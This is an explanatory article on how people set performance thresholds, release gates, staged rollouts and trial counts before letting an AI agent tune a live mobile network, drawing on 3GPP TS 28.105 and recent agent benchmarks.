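# Human-set performance thresholds for letting an AI agent go live in a network

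## What it means to set a threshold before an agent goes live

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions, such as changing a network setting, without a person directing each step. An organisation that wants to use an agent has to decide when it may go live, which means acting on real equipment, customers or traffic instead of in a test environment. The organisation can decide this at a release gate, a point that the agent may pass only if it meets stated conditions. A threshold is a numerical condition, a value that the agent must reach or must not exceed. People choose the value in advance, and the agent stays off the live network until it meets the threshold. The organisation can also use staged deployment, giving the agent real work in growing amounts and checking the results before each increase.

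### An agent on a mobile network

A mobile operator runs thousands of radio sites, whose antennas each cover an area called a cell. Engineers tune a cell by adjusting how far the antenna tilts towards the ground, how much power it transmits, and when a moving phone should pass to the next cell (handover). *Real-World Applications of AI in LTE and 5G-NR Network Infrastructure* (2026) describes software agents that learn to adjust all three by trial and feedback, with rewards for results such as higher data rates or less interference. Suppose an operator wants to use one of these agents, called the radio agent here, on its sites.

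Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026), engineers at the Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile, propose in *6G* a catalogue of what such an agent might read and change. It can read a cell's current parameters, its list of neighbouring cells and the network's performance counters. It can change antenna parameters and the offset that makes phones favour one cell over another at handover. The catalogue is part of a design that nobody has yet validated as a whole, but it gives a fair idea of the access involved. The radio agent reads those data and can change tilt, power and handover offset.

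Suppose the agent tilts an antenna too far down while trying to reduce interference in a town centre. Phones near the mast get a cleaner signal, but customers a few streets beyond get a weak one or none, and their phones crowd onto the next site. Calls drop and downloads slow. Tilting the antenna up instead would have sent its signal into neighbouring cells and worsened service for customers of sites the agent never changed. A wrong handover offset can leave a phone connected to a fading cell until the call fails. Engineers have to account for these interactions in any tuning work. The agent in *Site-Specific Cell Shaping* (2026), for example, accounts for overlapping coverage and interference when it proposes changes to several sites at once. Measuring only the site the agent changed can miss most of the damage.

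### The parts of a release gate

A usable gate has five parts. The entries for the radio agent below are invented.

| Part | Meaning | Radio agent |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | The quantity that someone measures | Share of calls that drop, at the changed site and all its neighbours |
| Threshold | The value to reach, or not to exceed | At most 0.05 percentage points above the rate under the original settings |
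| Test conditions | The data, environment and duration of the test | Four weeks of recorded traffic from 300 sites, busy hours included |
| Approver | The person or body with authority to let the system through | Head of network operations |
| Consequence of failing | What happens if the agent misses the threshold | The agent stays off the network, and a corrected version takes a new test |

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a similar list for mandatory checks: each needs an input, a pass/fail rule, a version, an owner and an action on failure. The paper covers agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools or workflows, and Lonkar has tested the scheme only in simulation, but the same logic applies to any new version of an agent.

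People need to choose the threshold's metric carefully. Developers train many network controllers by reinforcement learning, in which the software learns to raise a numerical reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook with a long treatment of network control, Bista (2026) treats this reward as a training signal, not a test score, and recommends judging the controller on delay, packet loss, energy use and similar measures. Averages can also mislead, because a controller can have a good mean delay but a bad 95th percentile, meaning that the slowest twentieth of its traffic fares poorly. In one of Bista's code examples, service counts as satisfactory only if delay is at most 25 milliseconds and packet loss is at most 1%, so a good figure on one cannot make up for a bad figure on the other.

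One threshold is therefore rarely enough, and Lonkar gives a way to combine several. Let Δ be the new version's average score minus that of a comparison version, with higher scores better. The new version must improve on at least one main objective by a worthwhile amount, Δ ≥ δ. Any loss on each capability the organisation wants to protect must stay within a tolerance, Δ ≥ −ε. Other conditions, such as limits on which tools the agent may use, must be met whatever the scores. The radio agent might have to raise data rates by at least 2%, keep any increase in dropped calls within tolerance, and never exceed the operator's licensed power.

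A threshold also depends on which version the new agent is compared with. Lonkar measures performance on the main objective against the version now in use, but measures protected capabilities against a fixed reference. If the operator compared each new radio agent only with its predecessor, and allowed the dropped-call rate to rise by 0.05 percentage points each time, ten approvals could raise it by half a percentage point even though each one met the rule.

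People have to fix all of this before they see results. Otherwise, a team that has just measured a rise of 0.06 points will find reasons to set the limit at 0.07. Lonkar also requires the developers to freeze the agent before anyone draws the test data, and does not allow those data to be used for another test once the developers have used the results to improve the agent. These rules guard against a false pass, which is the approval of a system whose true performance is below the threshold. Luck can also produce a false pass, so the number of trials matters, and Lonkar requires the lower end of the statistical margin of error, not just the average, to clear the threshold. A test can therefore be inconclusive, in which case the existing version stays in place, as it would after a clear failure.

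### Four jobs that may fall to different people

Someone has to choose the threshold, measure performance, approve the release, and be able to stop the agent later. These are separate jobs, even when one person does them all.

Choosing the threshold means deciding how much harm is acceptable, which no test can settle. In its *AI RMF Core* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks organisations to determine their risk tolerance and write it down. The document is part of a voluntary framework now under revision. Soldani and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to people even in a highly automated network, where operators still "set the objectives and thresholds".

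Published advice is less uniform on who should measure an agent's performance. NIST says regular assessments should involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. The sample division of labour in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, has product teams both build an agent and test it before deployment, though a product team can contain separate testers. Inflated scores can make even a strict threshold ineffective, as Lonkar's simulation shows. The simulation required a gain of 0.05, and about half of the simulated updates were harmful, with a true effect of −0.10. When the scoring method overstated every gain by 0.25, the harmful updates appeared to gain 0.15. A gate that used those scores uncorrected accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated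 campaigns. A gate that estimated the overstatement from separate data and subtracted it accepted none. But the corrected gate failed in every campaign of a further run, in which the separate data showed an overstatement of only 0.05.

The approver uses the measurement to decide whether to release the agent. An agent must meet the threshold to be released, but meeting it does not necessarily oblige the approver to release the agent. For example, the head of network operations might hold back a passing agent during a week of storms. NIST places responsibility for decisions about deployment risk with executive leadership. It can be hard to find anyone who can vouch for a whole radio network. *OpenTwin* (2026), a paper on testing control software for multi-vendor networks, points out that no single party owns both the controller and the equipment it controls, so none can certify an action from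 end to end.

When someone has to stop the agent, speed matters more than seniority. Lonkar asks that, before the agent gets any live work, people set a condition for stopping it and name who has the authority to do so. For the radio agent, that should probably be whoever is on night duty in the operations centre, who may have had no part in approving it.

### From offline test to full use

Engineers usually put a new agent through a series of checks, each closer to real service than the last. For network controllers, Bista's sequence is offline evaluation, simulator stress tests, replay in a digital twin (a software copy of the network), shadow mode, a limited canary deployment, and full deployment. Grouping the simulator and the twin as emulation leaves five steps.

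An offline test runs on stored or invented cases and touches no live system, so no customer is at risk. Engineers give the radio agent last month's counters, collect the settings it proposes and score them. But the records show how phones behaved under the old settings, so the engineers must estimate how they would have behaved under the proposed ones.

Emulation partly fills that gap, because the agent runs in an environment built to behave like the live one and its changes have simulated consequences. *From RAN Control to Agentic Intelligence* (2026) describes a design in which a digital twin tests each radio-control application, and searches for good parameters, before the application reaches the network. Customers are safe during this testing, but a false pass could harm them later. *OpenTwin* warns that a twin can approve unsafe actions if it has drifted from the real network without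 anyone noticing.

In a shadow run, the agent works on live data while the operator records its decisions but does not carry them out. The radio agent might propose a new tilt for a site at 6 p.m. on a Friday, and the existing system would go on controlling the antenna. The agent's choices pose no risk to customers, and working with real traffic, including its delays and gaps, exposes faults that tidier tests miss. In experiments with embodied agents, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found that shadow runs exposed an average of 17 cases of policy drift per repetition that tests in an isolated environment had not caught. They also exposed 8 cases of unstable retrying. However, because the operator never applies the proposed tilt, a shadow run cannot measure how phones would respond to it. Bista's sample code for a shadow run compares the predicted cost of the new controller's action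 with that of the old one's, so the comparison depends on the accuracy of the prediction.

Customers first bear a risk in a canary release, a staged deployment that starts with a small share of traffic, sites or users. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how the company releases software, calls the part of the service that receives the change the canary and the rest the control. If the canary's error rate differs too much from the control's, the team pauses the release and reverses the change. The canary's size limits the harm, and cloud engineers have worked out how to calculate that limit. In a radio network, an agent running on 20 sites in one town also affects the surrounding sites, which exposes their customers to the risk and makes those sites a poor control group. Google gives the same warning about software services in which a bad canary can harm the control's performance.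 The operator would do better to compare the town with a similar one some distance away.

A canary can be limited by more than geography. IMDA suggests limiting an early rollout by who uses the agent, which tools it has or which systems it can reach. The radio agent could start with one-degree tilt changes and no access to power settings.

Full deployment exposes every customer to the agent's mistakes, so by then the operator should have a working rollback, meaning a way to return to the previous version or settings after a problem. Bista makes a tested rollback a condition of full deployment. Soldani and colleagues note that disabling an agent does not restore the network, because the antenna tilts it has set remain in place. The operator therefore needs a stored copy of the earlier settings for every site the agent touched. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) adds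 that returning to an older model may also mean returning to the older data definitions and transformations on which it depends. *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends rehearsing the rollback, because a team that first tries it during an incident may discover missing permissions or mismatched versions. Even a successful rollback cannot undo some harm, such as a customer's dropped emergency call.

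### Evidence before exposure, evidence through exposure

At a release gate, the operator requires evidence before it exposes customers to the agent, while in staged deployment it gathers evidence by exposing a few of them. Staged deployment is useful because testing has limits. Google observes that a test environment never matches the live service exactly and that some defects will get through. However, the live network is a bad place to discover that an agent is unsafe, and *OpenTwin* notes that trial-and-error learning there can make service unstable.

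An operator can combine thresholds with staged deployment by putting a gate at the entrance to each stage. Bista's sample plan for a network controller requires the risk estimated in shadow mode to stay below a threshold for 48 hours of replay before the canary begins. Lonkar likewise follows the offline gate with a canary that has its own pass criteria, and does not let the agent modify itself in the meantime, because the version under observation would then no longer be the version that passed. Staged deployment without thresholds is possible but weaker, because a team that widens the rollout when nothing has obviously gone wrong is relying on its own alertness and on customer complaints to catch problems.

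### Approving an agent and approving its actions

Letting the radio agent through a gate authorises it to make changes that nobody has seen yet, whereas approving an action authorises one change, such as a two-degree tilt at one site. An operator might ask why the gate is needed if an engineer can review every change.

The main reason is the number of decisions. For a dense national network, Soldani and colleagues assume, for illustration, about a million configuration decisions a day, or nearly twelve a second. Some decisions are also too fast for a person to review. *OpenTwin*, for example, deals with control programs whose decisions take effect on the network within seconds. IMDA also warns that reviewers become numb to alerts and trust the machine too much. It would reserve human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual. It suggests tracking how often reviewers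 reject or modify a proposal and how long they take, since very few rejections or very fast answers may be signs of rubber-stamping.

Software can take over part of the checking. The design by Soldani and colleagues assigns each proposed action a risk tier. It runs high-impact changes through a digital twin if the task can be simulated, and generally blocks an action when it cannot establish that the action is within bounds. So the radio agent could meet its threshold for going live and still need an engineer's consent to cut a site's power sharply, but not to adjust tilt by a degree.

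Operators can also use the record of individual approvals to decide whether the agent has met a later threshold. An operator might decide beforehand to drop the engineer's review of small tilt changes once engineers have accepted 98% of the agent's proposals over three months. But an agent with poor settings would also pass that threshold if reviewers approved its proposals without reading them.

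## How the mobile network standard lets an operator set the threshold

A mobile operator usually buys its radio equipment and management software from outside suppliers, so to hold the radio agent to a threshold, it needs a way to send that threshold to a supplier's system and get test results back. 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes the specifications for mobile networks, provides one in TS 28.105, which covers the management of machine learning in 5G. 3GPP issues its specifications in numbered releases, and the European standards body ETSI republishes them. ETSI's edition of the Release 19 text, *5G; Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management*, is dated October 2025, and its edition of the Release 18 text, under the same title, is dated January 2025.

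The specification deals with models, the trained parts of AI software. The radio agent's model has learned how tilt, power and handover offsets affect service, and engineers can replace it while keeping the rest of the agent. 3GPP lists saving energy, balancing load between cells and improving handovers as radio tasks, and suppliers can add their own.

### Consumers and producers

In 3GPP's vocabulary, a "consumer" requests a service, such as testing a model, and a "producer" provides it. If an operator's engineer uses a supplier's management system to test the radio agent's model, the operator is the consumer and the system is the producer. But the consumer can also be a network function or a management program, so both the consumer and the producer may be software.

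Most of the obligations fall on producers. 3GPP uses "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. A testing system "shall" let an authorised consumer request a test and "shall" report how the model performed, while an emulation system "should" let the consumer request a report. The specification lists the controls for suppliers to build but does not require operators to use them.

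### A model's route into the network

Al-Kanani and Yao (2025) summarise the sequence in *AI/ML Management*, slides for the 3GPP working group responsible for the specification. The sequence has six steps when loading, activation and monitoring are shown separately.

| Step | What happens | If the result falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | The producer trains the model and checks it on a held-back part of the same dataset | The producer retrains it |
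| Testing | The producer runs the model on data that it used for neither training nor validation | The producer retrains it, on request or by itself |
| Emulation (optional) | The producer runs the model in an environment that imitates the live network | The producer retrains it |
| Loading | The producer makes the model available to the software that will run it | A model that missed its requirements should not get this far |
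| Activation | The consumer, or the producer under a policy, switches that software on | The software stays off |
| Monitoring | The producer compares the model's outputs with later network measurements | Someone retrains, replaces or switches off the model |

A consumer that requests training must state performance requirements, but 3GPP defines these as the performance expected on the training data. A model can do well on that data and badly on new data, so the operator should not release the radio agent based on that figure. Validation gives some protection, because the producer retrains the model if its results on the training data and the held-back data differ too much.

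The test is the better place to set a threshold. Either party can start it, and the consumer can set the required performance beforehand. If the model fails, the consumer may ask for retraining with particular data or with new performance requirements. TS 28.105 has no rule like Lonkar's against reusing test data once developers have learned from the results, so a weak model could eventually pass by luck or by overfitting to the test data. The consumer can reduce that risk by limiting the number of test iterations, which 3GPP gives as an example of a testing policy.

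A model can fail emulation by missing its own target or by harming other functions that were working well. The second kind of failure matters for the radio agent because its changes at one site can worsen service at the next.

Loading a model and activating it are separate actions, so the operator can still stop a model from going live after loading it. For example, it could load the radio agent's model at 300 sites overnight and activate it at ten of them first. The consumer can also restrict the range of a model's outputs, for instance to tilt changes of one degree. If the same equipment trains and runs the model, as can happen inside a 5G base station, there may be no loading step, and the operator then has to rely on its controls over testing and activation.

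During monitoring, the operator can choose how often the producer evaluates the model and set thresholds on network measurements that trigger retraining. If a model makes the network run badly, the operator can go back to an earlier model or run the network without machine learning. 3GPP envisages doing either without interrupting service.

A consumer that asks for an updated model can state a minimum performance gain, *g*. The producer may apply the update only if the new performance minus the old is at least *g*. At *g* = 0%, the producer should apply the update even without a noticeable gain, so it could apply a slightly worse model that happened to test well.

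### Two routes to loading

Clause 6.4.1.2 of the specification gives two ways to load a model. In the first, the consumer requests loading if the results of testing and any emulation meet its requirements. It can then monitor the loading and suspend, resume or cancel it. An operator using this route can still hold back a model that passed. The weakness is that the consumer decides after seeing the score, so it can justify accepting a model that narrowly missed the threshold. The loading request identifies the model but has no field for the threshold or the score, so the operator needs its own record of why it approved the model.

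In the second, the producer loads models without a specific request, under a policy the consumer has set. 3GPP suggests three conditions: a threshold on the new model's test performance, a threshold on the current model's performance in live use, and a schedule of permitted times. The producer may load the model only when all the conditions are met. Whoever writes the policy therefore approves a rule in advance and may never see the individual models that pass.

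ETSI's text justifies this route by the need for more autonomous operation. Traffic at a base station changes with the hour and day of the week, so the producer may load different models at different times. The consumer can still suspend or cancel a loading that the producer has started, but only if someone is monitoring it.

A policy written in advance should also make it harder to adjust the threshold after seeing a result. 3GPP's data format marks the minimum gain for an update as invariant, meaning that nobody can change the value once the request exists. But the consumer can rewrite the loading policy at any time.

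### A loading policy for the radio agent

Suppose the operator wants its supplier's system to replace the radio agent's model whenever the old one becomes unreliable. Before each change of settings, the model predicts the dropped-call rate that will follow at the site and its neighbours. The operator counts a prediction as correct if it falls within 0.02 percentage points of the rate later measured, and defines accuracy as the share of correct predictions. For the test, it uses records of changes that engineers made in the past. Its policy, with invented figures, has three conditions:

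- The new model's accuracy in the test is at least 95%.
- The current model's accuracy in live use over the past four weeks is below 90%.
- The time is between 2 a.m. and 4 a.m.

The supplier's system trains a new candidate each month and applies the policy.

| Month | New model in the test | Current model in live use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 96% | 93% | The producer leaves the current model in place |
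| April | 96% | 88% | The producer loads the new model at 2 a.m. |
| May | 94% | 85% | The producer leaves the current model in place |

In May, after a stadium has opened and traffic has changed, the model loaded in April gets 15% of its predictions wrong. The candidate would probably do better, but it misses the threshold by one point, so the April model keeps changing antennas. A separate rule for switching off, which 3GPP also allows, would be a better remedy than lowering the threshold to 94%, which would let this candidate through but weaken the check on every later one. The operator could have the system deactivate the agent when live accuracy falls below 87% and run the sites on fixed settings until a candidate passes.

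3GPP's general format for AI policies combines a list of thresholds with a scope. The scope can be only one of these: a list of network elements, a time window or a geographical area. An operator that wanted to limit the agent to one town and to certain hours would have to set one of those limits by other means.

### What the named metrics measure

For testing, 3GPP lists accuracy, precision, recall, the F1 score and three error measures for numerical predictions. The list is open-ended, and the consumer can choose among the metrics that a producer supports.

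Suppose the operator has records of 1,000 past changes, of which 20 caused too many dropped calls, and a model has to pick out the harmful ones. It flags 25 changes and is right about 15. Its precision, the share of flagged changes that were harmful, is 15/25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of harmful changes that it flagged, is 15/20, or 75%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

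The model's accuracy, the share of all 1,000 changes that it classified correctly, is 98.5%. A model that flagged nothing would score 98%, so a threshold on accuracy alone would barely distinguish a useful model from a useless one. The operator would do better to set one threshold on recall, because customers lose calls when the model misses a harmful change, and another on precision, so that the model cannot pass by flagging every change.

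When a model predicts a number, the mean absolute error is the average size of its errors. The mean squared error squares each error before averaging, which gives large errors more weight, and the root mean squared error is the square root of that average. Ten errors of 0.1 points each give the same mean absolute error as nine perfect predictions and one error of a full point, but the mean squared error is 0.01 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. These measures don't fit easily into 3GPP's field for a performance score, which takes a percentage from 0 to 100, because they have no natural maximum and lower values are better. The operator and the supplier would have to agree on a conversion.

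All these metrics compare an output with a known right answer, which exists for a change that someone has made and measured but not for a tilt that nobody has tried. Accurate predictions also don't guarantee good actions. The agent could correctly predict more dropped calls and still make the change because its reward gives more weight to higher data rates. Each change also alters the traffic that the agent reads next, so a series of individually reasonable changes can leave the network in a state that no single test case covered.

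To judge an agent's actions, the operator needs to measure their effect on the network. 3GPP requires this mainly after the model goes live, when the producer also needs to evaluate the network performance that results from someone carrying out the model's output. But its formats also allow such a measurement before then. The name of a metric is free text, and a producer has to be able to describe a decision-making model by the objects it controls, the parameters it changes and the network metrics it tries to improve. The radio agent, for example, would control cells by changing tilt, power and handover offsets to improve dropped calls and data rates. The operator and producer could therefore agree on a score such as the percentage of emulated hours in which dropped calls stayed within the limit. This would set a threshold on the agent's effects, but its reliability would depend on the accuracy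 of the emulation.

### Testing software whose outputs vary

Engineers can test a conventional network function by giving it an input and checking for the one correct output. But the radio agent may choose a different antenna tilt for the same site after retraining, and both choices may be acceptable. Alavirad, Raghothaman and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *Principles and Methodologies for AI/ML Testing in Next Generation Networks*, a research report for the O-RAN ALLIANCE, an industry group that promotes open interfaces between different makers' radio equipment. The authors work for VIAVI, Keysight and Dell, and state that the views are their own, not the alliance's. VIAVI and Keysight sell test equipment, so they stand to gain from more testing, but the methods are standard in machine learning.

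Their basic advice is to measure accuracy when the expected values are known, and otherwise to measure whether the algorithm improves a key performance indicator, such as the share of dropped calls. They expect even a useful algorithm to make occasional mistakes, and judge it by the network's overall performance. A threshold for the radio agent would then apply to results over many decisions, with hard limits for the few mistakes that the operator cannot accept even once.

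An algorithm's performance also varies with traffic, signal strength and users' behaviour. One suggestion is to simulate conditions such as heavy congestion, watch how the algorithm adjusts, and add extreme inputs to see whether it stays stable. The operator could require the radio agent to pass separate tests for quiet nights, rush hour and football matches. The tests should also measure speed, because a handover setting chosen for a match crowd is of little use after the crowd has left.

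Suppliers often keep their algorithms secret, and 3GPP leaves them outside its standard. Alavirad and colleagues therefore expect closed-box testing, which uses only inputs and outputs, to suit mobile networks better than methods that need access to a model's internals. Such testing depends heavily on the operator's choice of test cases. In their worked example, a model classifies images of simulated street traffic in which most of the radio receivers lie along one diagonal. Accuracy rose on the training data but stayed flat on the validation data, which they took as a sign that the model would not generalise. They then flipped the images to put receivers on the other diagonal, but they had no correct labels for the flipped images, so they could measure only how certain the model was. A test set with the same bias as the training data would not have shown how the model handled the other diagonal.

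A model can become unreliable after passing a good test. The paper distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and results changes. For the radio agent, a new housing estate that doubles evening traffic would cause data drift. A new tower block that blocks the signal would cause concept drift, because the same antenna tilt would then give different coverage. The paper recommends regular checks for both, so the operator should treat a pass as evidence about the conditions tested and set a date to repeat the test.

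### Changes in Releases 19 and 20

In Release 18, a consumer could ask for an emulation report but had no standard way to choose the environment. Release 19 adds that choice and lets the consumer specify the scope and duration of the emulation. But emulation remains optional, and the text does not define how to trigger it.

The October text also does not list the kinds of environment. Nokia's *Input to DraftCR TS28.105 update ML inference emulation* (2025), a proposal from that August, listed a simulation, a digital twin, a test network, and the real network under constraints, such as during a maintenance window. Nokia also wanted the report to identify the environment, which would help an approver because a pass in a crude simulation is much weaker evidence than a pass on a test network. Including the real network stretches the meaning of emulation. Nokia's draft says that equipment set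 up for emulation carries no normal traffic, but it also contrasts the live network with a digital twin, which has no effect on users. An operator that used the live network would need a gate before the emulation as well as after it. 3GPP has continued to revise Release 19 since October. *Replace TS28105_AiMlNrm.yaml with the latest version in R19*, by ruiyue, a contributor to 3GPP's code repository, moved the specification's code file from version 19.4.0 to 19.5.0, with a 2026 copyright notice.

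Release 19 also covers reinforcement learning but does not support online mode, in which an agent learns from the network while acting on it. 3GPP acknowledges that in this mode testing and emulation may not take place as distinct steps, and a new version of the model may go into use automatically, which would leave no point at which to apply a release gate. In offline mode, the agent learns from recorded data, and its model may go through testing and emulation before deployment.

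The text is not entirely consistent on this, because it also lets a consumer choose the live network as the training environment and has a field for the performance loss the operator will tolerate during online training. If the network leaves the tolerated range, the producer can take other measures, such as returning to a method without reinforcement learning. The consumer should also be able to limit the settings the agent may try. These are human-set thresholds too, but they limit the harm an agent does while it learns and cannot show beforehand that it is fit to start.

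The Release 20 plan that Al-Kanani and Yao presented in July 2025 covered further study of every stage from training to live use, including emulation, and of reinforcement learning in particular. It also included delivering models to phones and the energy they consume. It had no item on threshold values or human approval.

### What the standard leaves open

TS 28.105 gives no values for the thresholds. That is reasonable, since a rural operator and one that serves a capital city may accept different risks, but it means an operator can follow the whole procedure and approve a model that meets a threshold of 50%. A customer or regulator therefore cannot judge how well an agent performs from compliance with the specification alone.

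The standard does not set a sample size either. The testing producer collects more data if the available data are "not sufficient", but the standard does not define "sufficient". A model that gets 192 of 200 cases right and one that gets 9,600 of 10,000 right both score 96%, though the first result is much weaker evidence that the model's true accuracy is above 95%. The producer also selects the test data, and the system that tests a model may be the one that trained it. An operator that wants independent measurement has to require it in the contract or run the test itself.

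The supplier can also end up choosing the metric, because 3GPP allows for consumers who lack the expertise to name one. Al-Kanani and Yao give the example of a consumer that asks for "high reliability", which the producer then translates into technical measures. If the operator does not check the translation, the supplier has in effect decided what its own product must achieve.

Finally, under the specification, the consumer has to be authorised but does not have to be a person. A management program could set the policy under which another program loads the radio agent's model. An operator that wants people to set the threshold has to arrange that through its own access rules, for example by letting only named engineers create or change loading policies. The data format helps the operator enforce such a rule because a policy change can trigger a notification. The head of network operations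 could subscribe to these notifications and find out the same night if a person or program had lowered the threshold.

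## What test scores show about network agents, and how many trials a threshold needs

3GPP leaves the operator to choose both the threshold and the number of test cases. Published benchmarks give a rough idea of how well current agents do network work. An agent's test score can differ from its true success rate, and the likely size of that difference determines how many trials the operator needs to run.

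### CTBench: diagnosing faults from recorded outputs

*CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 234 troubleshooting tasks drawn from real maintenance cases in telecom networks. Nearly all its authors work for Huawei, which makes network equipment. In 126 tasks, the agent must find the root cause of a fault. In one of these, a computer cannot reach a distant address because two ports on the same device are shut down, and a correct answer must name the device, both ports and the type of fault. In the other 108 tasks, the agent reconstructs the route traffic takes between two points, hop by hop.

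Fifteen engineers with an average of 20 years' experience wrote the tasks. Other experts then solved each one without seeing the answer, and the team dropped any task on which the author and the reviewer could not agree. The team kept 234 of 359 candidates, 154 of them only after revision. An operator that writes its own release test should expect to revise or drop many tasks too. If it left errors in 5% of the answer key, a perfect agent would score 95%.

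An answer counts as correct only if it fully matches the experts' answer. Yan and colleagues tested four combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model's commands and returns the results. Five human experts also divided the tasks among themselves and spent 40 to 60 minutes on each.

| Harness and model | Root causes correct | Routes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 47.6% | 88.0% |
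| Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 34.9% | 32.4% |
| Hermes Agent with Qwen3.7-Max | 25.4% | 40.7% |
| Hermes Agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.5% | 26.9% |
| Human experts | 81.0% | 96.3% |

Neither the agents nor the experts came close to a 95% threshold for root causes. Of the best agent's 66 wrong diagnoses, 28 left out at least one cause, 23 named the wrong type of fault and 13 put the right type in the wrong place. The harness also seems to matter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 26.9% of routes right in both Hermes Agent and Codex, but 14.8% in Claude Code. An operator that changes the harness should repeat the test, even if the model stays the same.

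Yan and colleagues also recorded whether each agent ran the checks that the experts considered necessary. The best agent skipped at least one check in 47 of its 60 correct diagnoses and in 93 of its 95 correct routes. This measure is strict, because the experts specified a single set of checks for each task and the test environment rejected equivalent commands. The agent may have had enough evidence for some of these answers anyway, but an engineer who has to act on a diagnosis needs to see the evidence for it.

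CTBench's main limit is that agents only read recorded command outputs, so they cannot repair a fault, change a device or see how a network responds. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not directly establish performance on live networks. The tasks also cover little of the radio network. CTBench could give some idea of whether the radio agent's model can explain a fault, but not of whether the agent chooses good antenna tilts. Each agent tried each task only once, so the scores do not show whether it would succeed again.

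### Newer models, and agents that change a network

OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.5, and they may do better on CTBench. Related tests suggest that diagnosis was still difficult for models released in the first half of 2026. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, reported that GPT-5.5 scored about 46% and Claude Opus 4.7 about 47% at finding the causes of cloud-software incidents. *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them* (2026) tested the later GPT-5.6 Sol on locating network faults. The model's F1 score was 0.672 unaided and 0.757 with a tool for formal reasoning about how faults produce symptoms.

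A newer model does not always score higher. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of attempts, while the older GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.4%. An operator should therefore require each new version to meet the threshold, even if its predecessor did.

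In *NetConfArena*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 20 turns to configure several routers in an emulated network, then ran hidden checks on how the network behaved. The best agent, which used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passed an average of 96.1% of the checks in each task, but passed every check in only 85.2% of the 480 tasks. This agent would meet a 95% threshold if it applied to checks, but not if it applied to whole tasks. For a live network, whole tasks are usually the better measure, since a route that is almost complete carries no traffic.

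The way an agent accesses the network can matter as much as its model. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) tested one model on adding, moving and removing sites on an emulated customer network. The model failed all six attempts with a raw command line. It succeeded in all six with an interface that accepts structured service requests, checks the result and reverses failed changes. The operator should test the radio agent through the same interface it will use on the live network.

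### One success and reliable success

A customer-service agent handles the same kind of request many times, so one success is weak evidence that it is dependable. To measure dependability, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can test several attempts and keep one that works. It does not suit a live network, because every antenna setting an operator tries there affects paying customers.

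If an agent succeeds on each independent attempt with probability *s*, then:

pass^k = s^k

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

At *s* = 0.95, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. A radio agent that made eight changes a night would get at least one wrong on about a third of nights. To get through 95% of nights without a mistake, it would need to succeed on about 99.4% of changes.

To estimate pass^k from a test, Yao and colleagues run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. They divide the number of ways to choose *k* of the successes by the number of ways to choose *k* of all the attempts, then average over tasks:

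pass^k = average of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For a task with six successes in eight attempts, pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%.

Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them every time, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of attempts but completed only 17.6% of tasks every time, so its failures were spread across more tasks. This difference matters when deciding whether an agent can go live, because an operator may be able to keep the agent away from the kinds of task it regularly fails, but can't do the same for failures that could occur on any task.

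### How many clean trials support a claim

Suppose the operator wants evidence that the radio agent causes a serious failure in fewer than 1% of its changes. Let *p* be the failure rate that it wants to rule out. An agent with exactly that rate would get through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The operator needs enough trials to make such luck unlikely, say no more than 5%:

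(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For *p* = 0.01 the formula gives 298.1, so the operator needs 299 clean trials. For *p* = 0.001 it needs 2,995. This is called 95% confidence, meaning that an agent with a failure rate of *p* or more would pass at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that an agent that passed has a 95% chance of being good enough, which also depends on how many of the agents tested are bad.

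The method is old. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes its use in mechanical and electrical engineering. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies it to safety tests of AI models and credits the underlying bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. According to the rule of three, *n* trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/*n*.

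A small test cannot show that an agent rarely does damage. Bracciale and colleagues found no damage to other customers' services in any run, but they ran their simpler task only 20 times with each interface, which can rule out only damage rates above about 14%. They note that claiming a rate below 1% would take a few hundred runs. They also suggest that operators need a rate of around one in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 runs without damage to demonstrate.

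Requiring a perfect record has a drawback, because a single unlucky failure sinks a good agent. An agent that truly fails once in 1,000 changes would get through 299 trials without a failure only 74% of the time. The operator can allow one failure if it runs more trials, so that:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure allowed |
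|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

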